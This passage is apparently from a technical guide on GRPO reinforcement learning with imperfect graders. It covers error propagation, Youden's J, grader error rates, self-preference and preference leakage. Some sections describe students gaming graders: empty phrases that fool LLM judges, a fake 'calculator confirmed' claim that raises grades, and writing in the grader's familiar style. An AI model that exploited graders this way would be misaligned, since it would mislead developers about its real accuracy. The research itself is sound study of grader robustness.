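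The main obstacle is cost. Each of the $G$ responses has $G-1$ others to face, and each comparison covers two responses, so a full set takes $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons. Doubling the group roughly quadruples the work:

| Group size | Calls to score each response | Calls to compare every pair once |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 28 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 |

A developer can save calls by comparing each response with only some of the others. With three opponents each, a group of eight needs 12 comparisons. But each response then has only four possible win rates, and its grade depends partly on which opponents it happened to face.

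## What the mathematics says about grading errors

GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group, so a wrong grade on one response changes what the student learns from all the others. This comparison cancels some errors and amplifies others. For right-or-wrong grades, we can predict from a single number whether random errors will slow, stop or reverse training.

### One wrong grade in a group of eight

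In the ice example, the grades were 7, 7, 6, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. If the grader overlooks the mistakes in the last response, H, and gives it an 8, the mean rises from 4 to 4.75 and the standard deviation from 2.12 to 2.33. The table also shows the opposite error, in which the grader marks H correctly but gives response A a 2 instead of a 7.

| Response | Advantage with correct grades | H graded 8 instead of 2 | A graded 2 instead of 7 |
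|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.41 | 0.96 | −0.74 |
| B | 1.41 | 0.96 | 1.94 |
| C | 0.94 | 0.54 | 1.41 |
| D, E | −0.47 | −0.75 | −0.20 |
| F, G | −0.94 | −1.18 | −0.74 |
| H | −0.94 | 1.39 | −0.74 |

When H gets an 8, it has the highest advantage in the group, so training makes this bad response more likely. A and B lose about a third of their advantage. Training also discourages D, E, F and G more strongly than it should, even though the grader graded them correctly.

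The error on A raises the advantages of the other good responses. B is now the only response graded 7, and its advantage is now 1.94. If A and B are similar, the student still learns from B much of what it should have learned from A.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$ responses, which limits how much one grade can distort the update. For a group of eight, the limit is 2.65. But as one grade becomes more extreme, the differences among the other advantages shrink towards zero. If the grader mistakenly grades H on a scale of 0 to 100 and the software records an 80, H's advantage is 2.64, while A and B get −0.27 and F and G get −0.47. Training then discourages the best responses along with the worst. Software that rejects grades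 outside the scale prevents this failure.

### Errors that cancel

Advantages depend only on how the grades compare within the group. Hou (2026) points out in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that they stay the same if every grade rises by the same amount or is multiplied by the same positive number. A grader that gives two extra points to every answer about ice would raise the grades to 9, 9, 8, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4 without changing the advantages. Halving every grade wouldn't change them either. Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the extra points still cancel, but halving the grades halves the advantages.

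A grader can therefore be too lenient on one topic and too harsh on another without misleading the student, as long as the error is the same for every response in a group. Two extra points for long answers would not cancel, because answers in a group differ in length. The shifted grades also have to fit within the scale. With three extra points and a maximum of 9, responses A, B and C would all get a 9, and the student would no longer learn that C is worse than the other two.

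### Small differences that become large

If seven responses get 7.0 and one gets 7.1, the one with 7.1 has an advantage of 2.65. It would have the same advantage if it got 9 and the others got 0.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each grade as the response's true quality plus random noise. It argues that dividing by the standard deviation helps when the grades are reliable but does harm when they are noisy and close together, because it then enlarges mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the random error in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's grades, so halving the grades' standard deviation quadruples the bound.

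Noise can also give an advantage the wrong sign, so that training discourages a response that is better than average. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this for independent errors that follow a bell curve. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of one point, and a response's true grade is one standard deviation above its group's mean. Its advantage has the wrong sign about 1% of the time if the true grades are spread as widely as in the ice example, 14% if the true grades have a standard deviation of one point, and 30% if they have a standard deviation of half a point.

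Right-or-wrong grades limit the magnification. In a group of eight with mixed grades, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with fractional grades. It describes students trained to recommend films and other items, using suggestions that people had posted on Reddit. If a film's grade is the share of people who named it, a film named by one person in 40 can get the same advantage as one named by all 40. One 3-billion-parameter student trained this way diverged after about 850 steps, but a different student, with 2 billion parameters and a control on the length of its lists, trained normally.

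A small bonus can have a large effect for the same reason. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents given a small bonus for predicting what would happen next. When every attempt in a group failed at the main task, only the bonus differed, and dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the bonus's weight. Training collapsed at every weight the researchers tried, across a tenfold range. A small bonus for clear writing could likewise dominate training on questions where all the student's answers are wrong.

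### Youden's J

With right-or-wrong grades, two rates describe a grader whose errors are random: its false-positive rate $a$ among wrong responses and its false-negative rate $b$ among right ones. A wrong response has an expected grade of $a$, and a right response has an expected grade of $1-b$. The difference between them is Youden's J:

$$J=(1-b)-a=1-a-b$$

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts 60% of responses whether or not they are right has a J of 0. If a grader accepts wrong responses more often than right ones, J is negative.

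Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of a language model that graded answers to MATH-500, a selection of competition problems. The model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Its J is therefore 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or 0.50.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. If the grader accepts a share $q$ of the responses, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a large group, the average advantage of the right responses therefore exceeds that of the wrong ones by

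$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use this gap as the basis for their analysis of training. The next table shows the gap for the MATH-500 grader, assuming its error rates are the same for every question.

| Share of the student's answers that are right | Share the grader accepts | Gap with a perfect grader | Gap with this grader | Gap that remains |
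|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 3.33 | 1.03 | 31% |
| 50% | 59% | 2.00 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 90% | 79% | 3.33 | 1.23 | 37% |

When the student gets half its answers right, the grader's errors cut the gap roughly in half, in line with J. On a hard question, they cut it by more than two thirds. A perfect grader would accept only 10% of the answers, and dividing by the resulting small standard deviation would enlarge the gap. This grader's false positives bring the acceptance rate to 39%, which raises the standard deviation and removes most of that enlargement.

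### From the gap to the course of training

Rad and colleagues reduce each question to a choice between a right and a wrong answer. Let $w$ be the probability that the student answers wrongly. Training acts on the log-odds of a wrong answer, $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$, which can be any real number while $w$ stays between 0 and 1.

1. Wrong answers make up a share $w$ of the responses, and each changes the log-odds in proportion to its advantage times $1-w$. Right answers make up a share $1-w$, and each acts in the opposite direction, in proportion to its advantage times $w$. The sum is $-w(1-w)$ times the gap.
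2. A small change in the log-odds changes $w$ by $w(1-w)$ times as much. The same change therefore has little effect when the student is almost always right or almost always wrong.

Multiplying these together gives the speed at which the share of wrong answers changes, where $\eta$ is the learning rate:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Every factor after the minus sign except J is positive as long as the student is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer and eventually disappear. If J is zero, the student drifts at random. If J is below zero, wrong answers become more common and eventually replace the right ones. A student that never gets a question right stays at $w=1$, because there are no right answers to reinforce.

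Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is positive, errors slow the student down but don't change where it ends up. The type of error affects how fast the student improves late in training. Doubling the training time then cuts the remaining wrong answers to a quarter if the grader never rejects a right answer, but only to half if it sometimes does.

The equation extends to questions with several right approaches. The approach the student used most often at the start then crowds out the other right ones, even if the grader accepts all of them equally. The student can therefore lose variety even with a perfect grader. Wrong approaches instead become more evenly spread as their total share falls.

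### A test on programming problems

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a student model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs. Unit tests, rather than a larger model, graded each program by running it and checking its output. The researchers then reversed some verdicts at random to set the error rates.

The student trained on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. The researchers repeated each setting five times and measured the share of 594 other problems that the student solved on its first attempt, which was 12.8% before training.

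| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Training changed direction at J = 0, as the equation predicts, but the size of the changes fits less well. A J of −0.1 should act more slowly than a J of 0.3, yet it removed nearly all of the student's ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing student may have written responses that exceeded the length limit, which the software graded as zero. Those zeros would have added false negatives and could have lowered J further.

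At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula for the gap offers an explanation. On a problem the student solves 12.8% of the time, the gap is 1.56 with only false negatives but 0.68 with only false positives. False negatives make acceptance rarer on such a problem, which reduces the standard deviation and enlarges the remaining signal. On a problem the student solves 87.2% of the time, the two values swap, and false negatives do more harm.

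*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found more harm from false negatives than from false positives. Its students had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained on GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems. The formula would predict this result if the students got most problems right. That is plausible for the larger student but less so for the smaller one at the start of training.

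### Can more training make up for the errors?

If errors affect only the speed of training, more computation should close the gap. Rad and colleagues estimate that a grader with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. The figures for the MATH-500 grader fit this estimate on questions that the student gets right half the time, but on questions it gets right 10% of the time, training starts at less than a third of the normal speed. Their programming experiment ended after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind, so it could not show whether they would have caught up.

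In the GSM8K experiments, the students trained on noisy grades stayed behind even when the researchers greatly increased the number of responses per question. This suggests that more computation does not make up for inaccurate grades. However, the result only partly tests the equation, because the equation is about longer training, while more responses per question mainly make each update less random.

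Hou's results are more favourable. A 1-billion-parameter student trained on GSM8K for 80 steps while software reversed 10% of the verdicts (J = 0.8). Two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement from exact grades. With 30% of verdicts reversed (J = 0.4), two runs achieved 61% and 83%, although Hou measured these after 60 steps and on different questions.

Hou argues that random reversals only shift and shrink the expected grades, and that GRPO's normalisation cancels both effects. It does cancel the shift, but not all of the shrinkage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the grades the student receives, which includes the variation caused by errors. On a question with a 50% success rate, that standard deviation is 0.5 with or without reversals, so reversing 10% of verdicts reduces the normalised gap between right and wrong answers from 2.0 to 1.6. The rest of Hou's explanation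 is more convincing. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, adjusts the size of its steps to the size of recent updates, which can make up for a signal that is weaker across all questions. Random errors also partly cancel over many groups. When Hou used the same grader with 10% reversals to pick the best of 32 answers, where errors cannot cancel, it kept only 57% of the possible gain.

### Why a false positive counts most on hard questions

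An accepted response has a grade of 1 and the group's mean is $q$, so its advantage is $1-q$ divided by the standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, simplifies this, along with the advantage of a rejected response:

$$A_{\text{accepted}}=\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},\qquad A_{\text{rejected}}=-\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

| Accepted responses in a group of eight | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
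|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

If a question is so hard that all eight responses are wrong, the student should learn nothing from the group. But if the grader accepts one of them by mistake, that response gets an advantage of 2.65. On an easier question with six right responses and two wrong ones, a wrong response accepted by mistake gets only 0.38. False negatives have the largest effect on easy questions. If the grader rejects a right response and accepts the other seven, the rejected response gets −2.65.

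A false positive has 2.65 times as much influence on the student when it is the only accepted response in its group as when it is one of four. Bay and Yearick show that the update moves the student towards the average accepted response and away from the average rejected one, so a lone false positive makes up the whole accepted average instead of a quarter of it. Its influence is less than four times as large because the update for the whole group is smaller when only one response is accepted.

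The formula uses the acceptance rate within the group, which can differ from the student's true rate. A mixed group of eight has an acceptance rate of at least 12.5%, even if the student is right only 5% of the time. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that mixed groups understate the advantage of right answers to hard questions. At the true rate of 5%, the formula would give a right answer an advantage of 4.36, but in a mixed group of eight it gives at most 2.65. A wrong answer that the grader accepts also gets at most 2.65.

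False positives also make up a larger share of accepted answers when the question is hard. With the MATH-500 grader, 78% of accepted answers would be wrong if the student got 10% right, compared with 29% at a success rate of 50% and 4% at 90%. Because this grader accepts wrong answers so often, acceptance is common even on the hard question, and each false positive there gets an advantage of only about 1.3. A stricter grader accepts fewer wrong answers but gives each one a larger advantage.

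False positives largely cancel when they fall at random among wrong answers, because they push the student in a different direction each time, but they add up when they keep falling on the same kind of answer.

### Training with a KL penalty

Rad and colleagues' main result assumes that there is no KL penalty. Mroueh analyses GRPO with the penalty and proves that it raises the share of accepted responses above that of the reference model. If each round of training fully optimises the objective, the acceptance rate after round $n$ is approximately

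$$q_n=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-q_{\text{ref}}}{q_{\text{ref}}}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{q_{n-1}(1-q_{n-1})}}\right)}$$

Here $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the fraction of the reference model's answers that the grader accepts, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $q_{\text{ref}}$ is 30% and $\beta$ is 2, the acceptance rate rises to 56% after one round and then settles at 54%. If $\beta$ is 0.5 instead, the rate approaches 100%.

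Mroueh calls this rate the probability of success, but the proof doesn't require accepted answers to be correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude from this that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) adds random grading errors to Mroueh's formula and tracks the share of answers that are actually right. The errors multiply the exponent by J, and the standard deviation in the exponent becomes that of the noisy grades. The paper proves that the student still improves on the reference model if J is positive, but settles at a lower accuracy than it would with perfect grades.

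For a question that the reference model gets right 30% of the time, training with a perfect grader raises accuracy to 54% when $\beta$ is 2, while training with the MATH-500 grader raises it to 42%. When $\beta$ is 0.5, accuracy reaches nearly 100% and 81%, respectively. Longer training doesn't close the gap, because the penalty pulls the student back towards the reference model and the imperfect grader's weaker signal can't move it as far away. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add a penalty to their equation. They also find that the penalty keeps wrong answers from taking over completely when J is negative. Grading errors can therefore leave the final accuracy unchanged only when training has no penalty.

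El Mansouri and colleagues use their analysis to correct the updates for known error rates. Researchers have also tested other changes to the optimiser.

### When error rates vary

A grader's error rates depend on the question, although the equation treats J as one fixed number. A grader with an average J of 0.5 may have a negative J on the problems it can't solve. Training then makes the student worse on those problems, even while its overall accuracy rises. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the grades on 30% of the questions, which gives an average J of 0.4 but a J of −1 on the affected questions. Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter student, collapsed. Training still worked well for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, even with the grades reversed on 40% of the questions. The experiment used PPO instead of GRPO, but it still shows that an average J alone can't predict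 the outcome for a particular student.

Errors also cluster within groups. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter student, graded by rule-based programs. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. By a standard formula from survey statistics, eight answers with this correlation carry as much information about the errors as

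$$\frac{8}{1+7\times0.53}=1.7$$

independent ones. The correlation was high for square roots and intervals but close to zero for answers with units. Part of it may simply reflect the difficulty of the questions, which Xin did not separate from the form of the answers. A clustered error is not always worse for training. If all eight answers are right and the grader rejects all of them because of how they are written, every advantage is zero, and the student loses a chance to learn without learning anything false.

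Error rates can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers whose false-positive rate was 32% on a weak model's answers and 83% on a strong model's. For the strong model, J is positive only if the grader accepts more than 83% of right answers. Measuring J on the untrained student's answers may therefore far overstate its value by the end of training.

### Errors the student can learn to trigger

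The equation classes answers only as right or wrong and assumes that the grader treats all wrong answers alike. It does not hold if the grader is more likely to accept some wrong answers than others.

Suppose the earlier grader, which favours answers claiming a calculator confirmed the result, accepts 95% of answers with that claim, whether right or wrong. Among answers without it, the grader accepts 84% of right ones and 5% of wrong ones. If 2% of the student's right answers and 2% of its wrong ones make the claim, the grader accepts 84.2% of all right answers and 6.8% of all wrong ones. The difference, J, is 0.77, which looks safe.

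But training makes the claim more common, because the claim raises the expected grade even of right answers. Once every answer contains the claim, the grader accepts 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, so J is 0, although the grader has not changed.

J does not measure how often the student makes the claim at the start or how much the claim raises the grade, so *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) and other experiments plant such triggers.

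## Tests of graders on fixed answers: error rates, blind spots and preference for their own style

Youden's J is only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate it, and most published rates come from tests that don't involve training a student. Researchers collect a fixed set of responses whose quality they already know, have a grader score them, and count its mistakes. They may know the quality from an answer key, human votes or a panel of stronger models. Because the responses stay the same, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the grader's size or the wording of its prompt, and see how its verdicts change.

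### Error rates with a reference answer or a rubric

Programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language models more often err by accepting wrong ones. The table compares the MATH-500 grader from the previous section with other examples from the survey by Gupta and Joshi, with J calculated from the two rates.

| Grader | Task | False positives | False negatives | J |
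|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching program | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak language model | Medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak language model | Science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

AceMath-7B-RM is an exception, but its false-positive rate may be misleadingly low because the researchers made the wrong answers by artificially corrupting text. The rubric error rates count disagreements with a panel of frontier models, so they include the panel's mistakes. They also come from ordinary criteria. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, 18 graders had a J between 0.11 and 0.70.

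In one audit of 226,000 responses that a program had rejected, 38.5% were correct, and these differed from the reference answer mostly in language, formatting or notation. A language model that sees the reference can recognise many such answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested both kinds of grader on VerifyBench, a set of human-graded responses to reasoning questions. A widely used answer-matching program graded 67.0% of them correctly, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B graded 94.3% correctly.

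### Grading without a reference answer

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as graders without showing them the reference answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. All 15 answered 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions on general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model then graded answers from all 15, reasoning in writing before giving a verdict. The researchers balanced the number of right and wrong answers where they could.

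Gupta and Joshi found that graders rejected a larger share of correct answers as the problems got harder, from 0.6% in the easiest quarter of the problems to 49.0% in the hardest. Zhou and colleagues found a likely cause in the graders' written reasoning. A grader often solves the problem first and compares its result with the answer it is grading, so if it gets the problem wrong, it rejects a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false negatives contained such a mistake.

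False positives showed no clear trend with difficulty, but they depended on which model had written the answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model with less than half as many parameters as the grader. Gupta and Joshi cite these results as false positive rates of 32% and 83%.

The researchers calculated these rates on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. Their explanation is that weak models contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes, while a strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, producing a well-organised solution with a wrong answer. A separate language model checked the solutions for surface errors and found fewer in those from stronger models.

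Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as the grader, and graders tend to favour related models. That cannot be the main reason for the decline, because nearly all 15 graders showed it in all three subjects. It also appeared when Zhou and colleagues tested reasoning models and the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. However, the experiment compares different models at one moment. It makes a similar decline likely as a single student improves, but does not measure one.

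### Do larger graders err less?

Larger models usually grade more accurately because they solve more problems, and Zhou and colleagues found that a grader's accuracy rises with its ability to solve the problems itself. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose steadily with ability. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 65%, with right and wrong answers weighted equally, which corresponds to a J of 0.30. On easy problems, the largest gains in accuracy came only once the grader could solve about 90% of them.

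Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong answers. The small grader did nearly as well as GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones and on answers from strong models, but in those cases neither grader improved the answers much.

When a grader has a reference answer, its size matters less once it reaches a few billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues tested the same graders on VerifyBench, a harder version of it, and responses with no content.

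| Grader | Correct on VerifyBench | Correct on the hard version | Contentless responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 80.2% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 78.3% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 61.3% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 77.1% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 84.3% | 14.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 85.3% | 12.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 6.0% |

Qwen2.5-72B is more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary answers, but it accepted five times as many empty ones. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the acceptance rate for empty answers was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model's low rate was due to poor judgement, since it was right on only 55% of VerifyBench. A developer who chose a grader by its accuracy on ordinary answers would not detect this fault.

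### Blind spots

**Empty and generic responses.** The contentless responses in the table were blanks, single punctuation marks and short phrases that announce a solution without giving one. None matches a reference answer, so the errors do not come from a lack of knowledge. Part of the cause is that the prompt includes the question. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the response and the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-domain reasoning questions, where a grader often needs the question to judge the answer.

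Further training helped more. The researchers fine-tuned graders of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 solutions cut off after their first sentence, which they labelled wrong. The graders then accepted 0.1% and 0.8% of responses with no content and stayed accurate on VerifyBench. None of the test phrases had appeared in the added examples, but the test could not cover strings nobody had thought of. Gupta and Joshi report that a new search for strings could still fool other graders 8.75% to 31% of the time, even after those graders had been hardened against known strings.

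**Length.** Many graders give longer responses higher scores, but the size of the effect varies. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four graders and found a length bias in all of them except Skywork. Graders are usually measured by their agreement with human preferences, and that measure can hide such differences.

Graders can prefer fluent text that sounds knowledgeable to a plain answer, even when the fluent text misses the point. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse response, for example by going off topic or including factual errors, and another model had written the better one. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral grader, fine-tuned on judgements by GPT-3.5, chose the faulty response 73% of the time. In the cases the researchers examined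 closely, graders favoured text that was vivid and seemed deep, even though it did not address the question.

### Self-preference and deserved credit

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own text, or text like it, above equally good text. It is hard to measure because a strong model may rank its own answers first when they are in fact better.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes as the standard. They took pairs in which the grader had written one of the two responses and calculated

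$$P(\text{grader picks its own}\mid\text{people prefer it})-P(\text{grader picks the other}\mid\text{people prefer the other})$$

The bias score is the rate at which a grader agrees with people when they prefer its own response, minus the rate when they prefer the other response, so an impartial grader scores zero. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response and 42.5% when they preferred the other, a bias of 0.52. Five of the eight models in the test, all from 2023 or earlier, scored near or below zero.

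The figure for GPT-4 probably overstates its bias. People preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. When its response is better that often, many of the other 278 votes may be careless or a matter of taste, and even an impartial grader would often disagree with them.

Raw scores from newer graders can be misleading evidence of self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave its own texts an average score of 5.78 and other models' texts 4.92. Claude Opus 4.7 gave its own texts 4.01 and the others 3.50, while Grok 4.3 scored its own texts lower than the rest. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences between the texts.

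In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had each grader compare its own responses with those of Llama-3.1-70B. They used a panel of three other models to estimate true quality, and measured bias as the win rate a grader gave its own responses minus the win rate the panel gave them. The difference was 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. They concluded that larger models are less biased.

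Guessing is a simpler explanation for the small model's result. A grader that cannot tell the two responses apart picks its own about half the time. If its responses should win 8% of the comparisons, guessing alone makes it pick them about 42 percentage points too often.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. Suppose the grader's own answer to the coat problem was $68. Shown this answer beside the right one, $66, the grader may pick its own because it mistakenly treats 25% off and 10% on as 15% off. If so, it should be just as likely to pick a $68 answer from a different model. The researchers therefore replaced the grader's inferior response with another model's inferior response to the same question, and counted only the difference in how often the grader picked each one as self-preference.

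The next table gives their results for Qwen2.5 graders on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. A panel of other models decided which responses were worse.

| Grader size | Average probability of picking its own worse response | Excess over another model's worse response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
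| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model was guessing and had no self-preference. Larger graders picked their own response less often when it was the worse one, but more of their remaining errors depended on who had written the text. Across 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported also appeared when the grader judged another model's text. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant.

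The remaining preference for their own answers is large for some graders. On 50 multiple-choice exam questions that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, it gave its own answer a 62% chance of being the better one, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. On competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-70B showed no remaining preference for its own answers. Asking graders to reason before the verdict did not reliably reduce this preference, and often increased it for Qwen models.

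Evidence from medicine also points to a real preference for a model's own answers, though with a weaker control. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers that included their own. Every model ranked its own answer 0.32 to 2.94 positions higher than outside graders did, and the size of the gap did not follow the quality of the answers. The comparison with outside graders controls for answer quality, but a model with a mistaken medical belief would also overrate its own answer, even if it ignored authorship.

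The two causes lead to different faults in the student during training. If the grader and the student have learned the same false claim, the grader approves the mistake however the student words it. A grader that favours text like its own rewards a style that the student can learn without becoming more accurate.

### The familiarity account

No one tells the grader which text is its own, so something in the text must produce the preference. Wataoka and colleagues propose that graders favour text they find predictable. They measure this with perplexity, which for a response of $L$ tokens is

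$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_t\Big)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the grader itself would have given to token $t$. If it would have given every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. At one quarter, it is 4. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, since it wrote by choosing tokens it considered likely.

Wataoka and colleagues found that in four of the six open models they tested, low perplexity raised the grader's evaluation of a response more than it raised people's. When they compared responses of equal perplexity, most graders treated their own text and other models' text alike. These results suggest that self-preference is a special case of a preference for familiar text, and that a student model could get higher grades by writing text that is predictable to the grader. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4,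 the model with the strongest bias.

Later work partly supports this account. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that graders gave text from their own model family a probability of roughly 0.50 per token, against 0.25 for other text. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect of belonging to the same family by 61% but did not eliminate it. This is a correlation, and familiar text may have other qualities that raise its grades.

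*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested the account on short stories, using models from two families before and after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Post-training made the models' stories more predictable, but when the models graded pairs of stories, it increased their preference for the more predictable one by less than one percentage point. Post-training therefore does not seem to create this preference. Familiarity could still play a part, since a preference that existed before post-training would favour the more predictable stories that models write afterwards.

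If a grader prefers its own responses because of their style, giving both responses the same style should weaken the preference. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same lively style while keeping their content nearly unchanged. The excess that Llama-3.1-8B gave its own responses fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Both graders were pretrained models without instruction training, and some of the smaller model's excess may again come from guessing, which rewriting would not remove.

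### Related models and students trained on the grader's text

During training, the larger model usually grades a student model's text rather than its own. The student may come from the same model family or may have learned from the grader's answers.

Awuni and colleagues measured the family effect without having any model grade its own responses. They used a larger model (27 to 72 billion parameters) and a smaller one (7 to 9 billion) from each of four families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Graders from every family compared the same responses, to test whether a family's responses got more support from their own family's grader than from the other three. Qwen's responses received 62.0% of the support from the Qwen grader and 54.4% from the others. The gap was positive for all four families and averaged 6.7 percentage points. Neither differences in quality nor broad similarity of style explained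 it, although the style measure did not capture features such as lists or hedging.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied student models trained on the grader's text in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set of answers. The three larger models then compared the students' answers and graded them.

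For each student, the researchers average the two graders' win rates, then calculate the percentage by which the win rate from the student's own grader exceeds that average. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher. The researchers' score is the average of this percentage over both graders.

| Graders compared | Mistral students (7 billion) | Qwen students (14 billion) |
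|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama barely differed, so using the same model as teacher and grader does not always produce the bias. Within model families, the smallest students caused the most bias. The researchers suspect that small models mainly pick up the features that recur in every answer, such as format. The bias also grew with the share of the training data that the grader had written.

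These students learned by imitation, and the leakage affects comparisons between different students. GRPO compares responses from one student, so a bonus given to all of them cancels out. The bias still affects training if some responses in the group resemble the grader's text more than others. It also matters after training, when a developer uses the same grader to compare the finished student with a competitor's model.

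### Graders that learn from other graders

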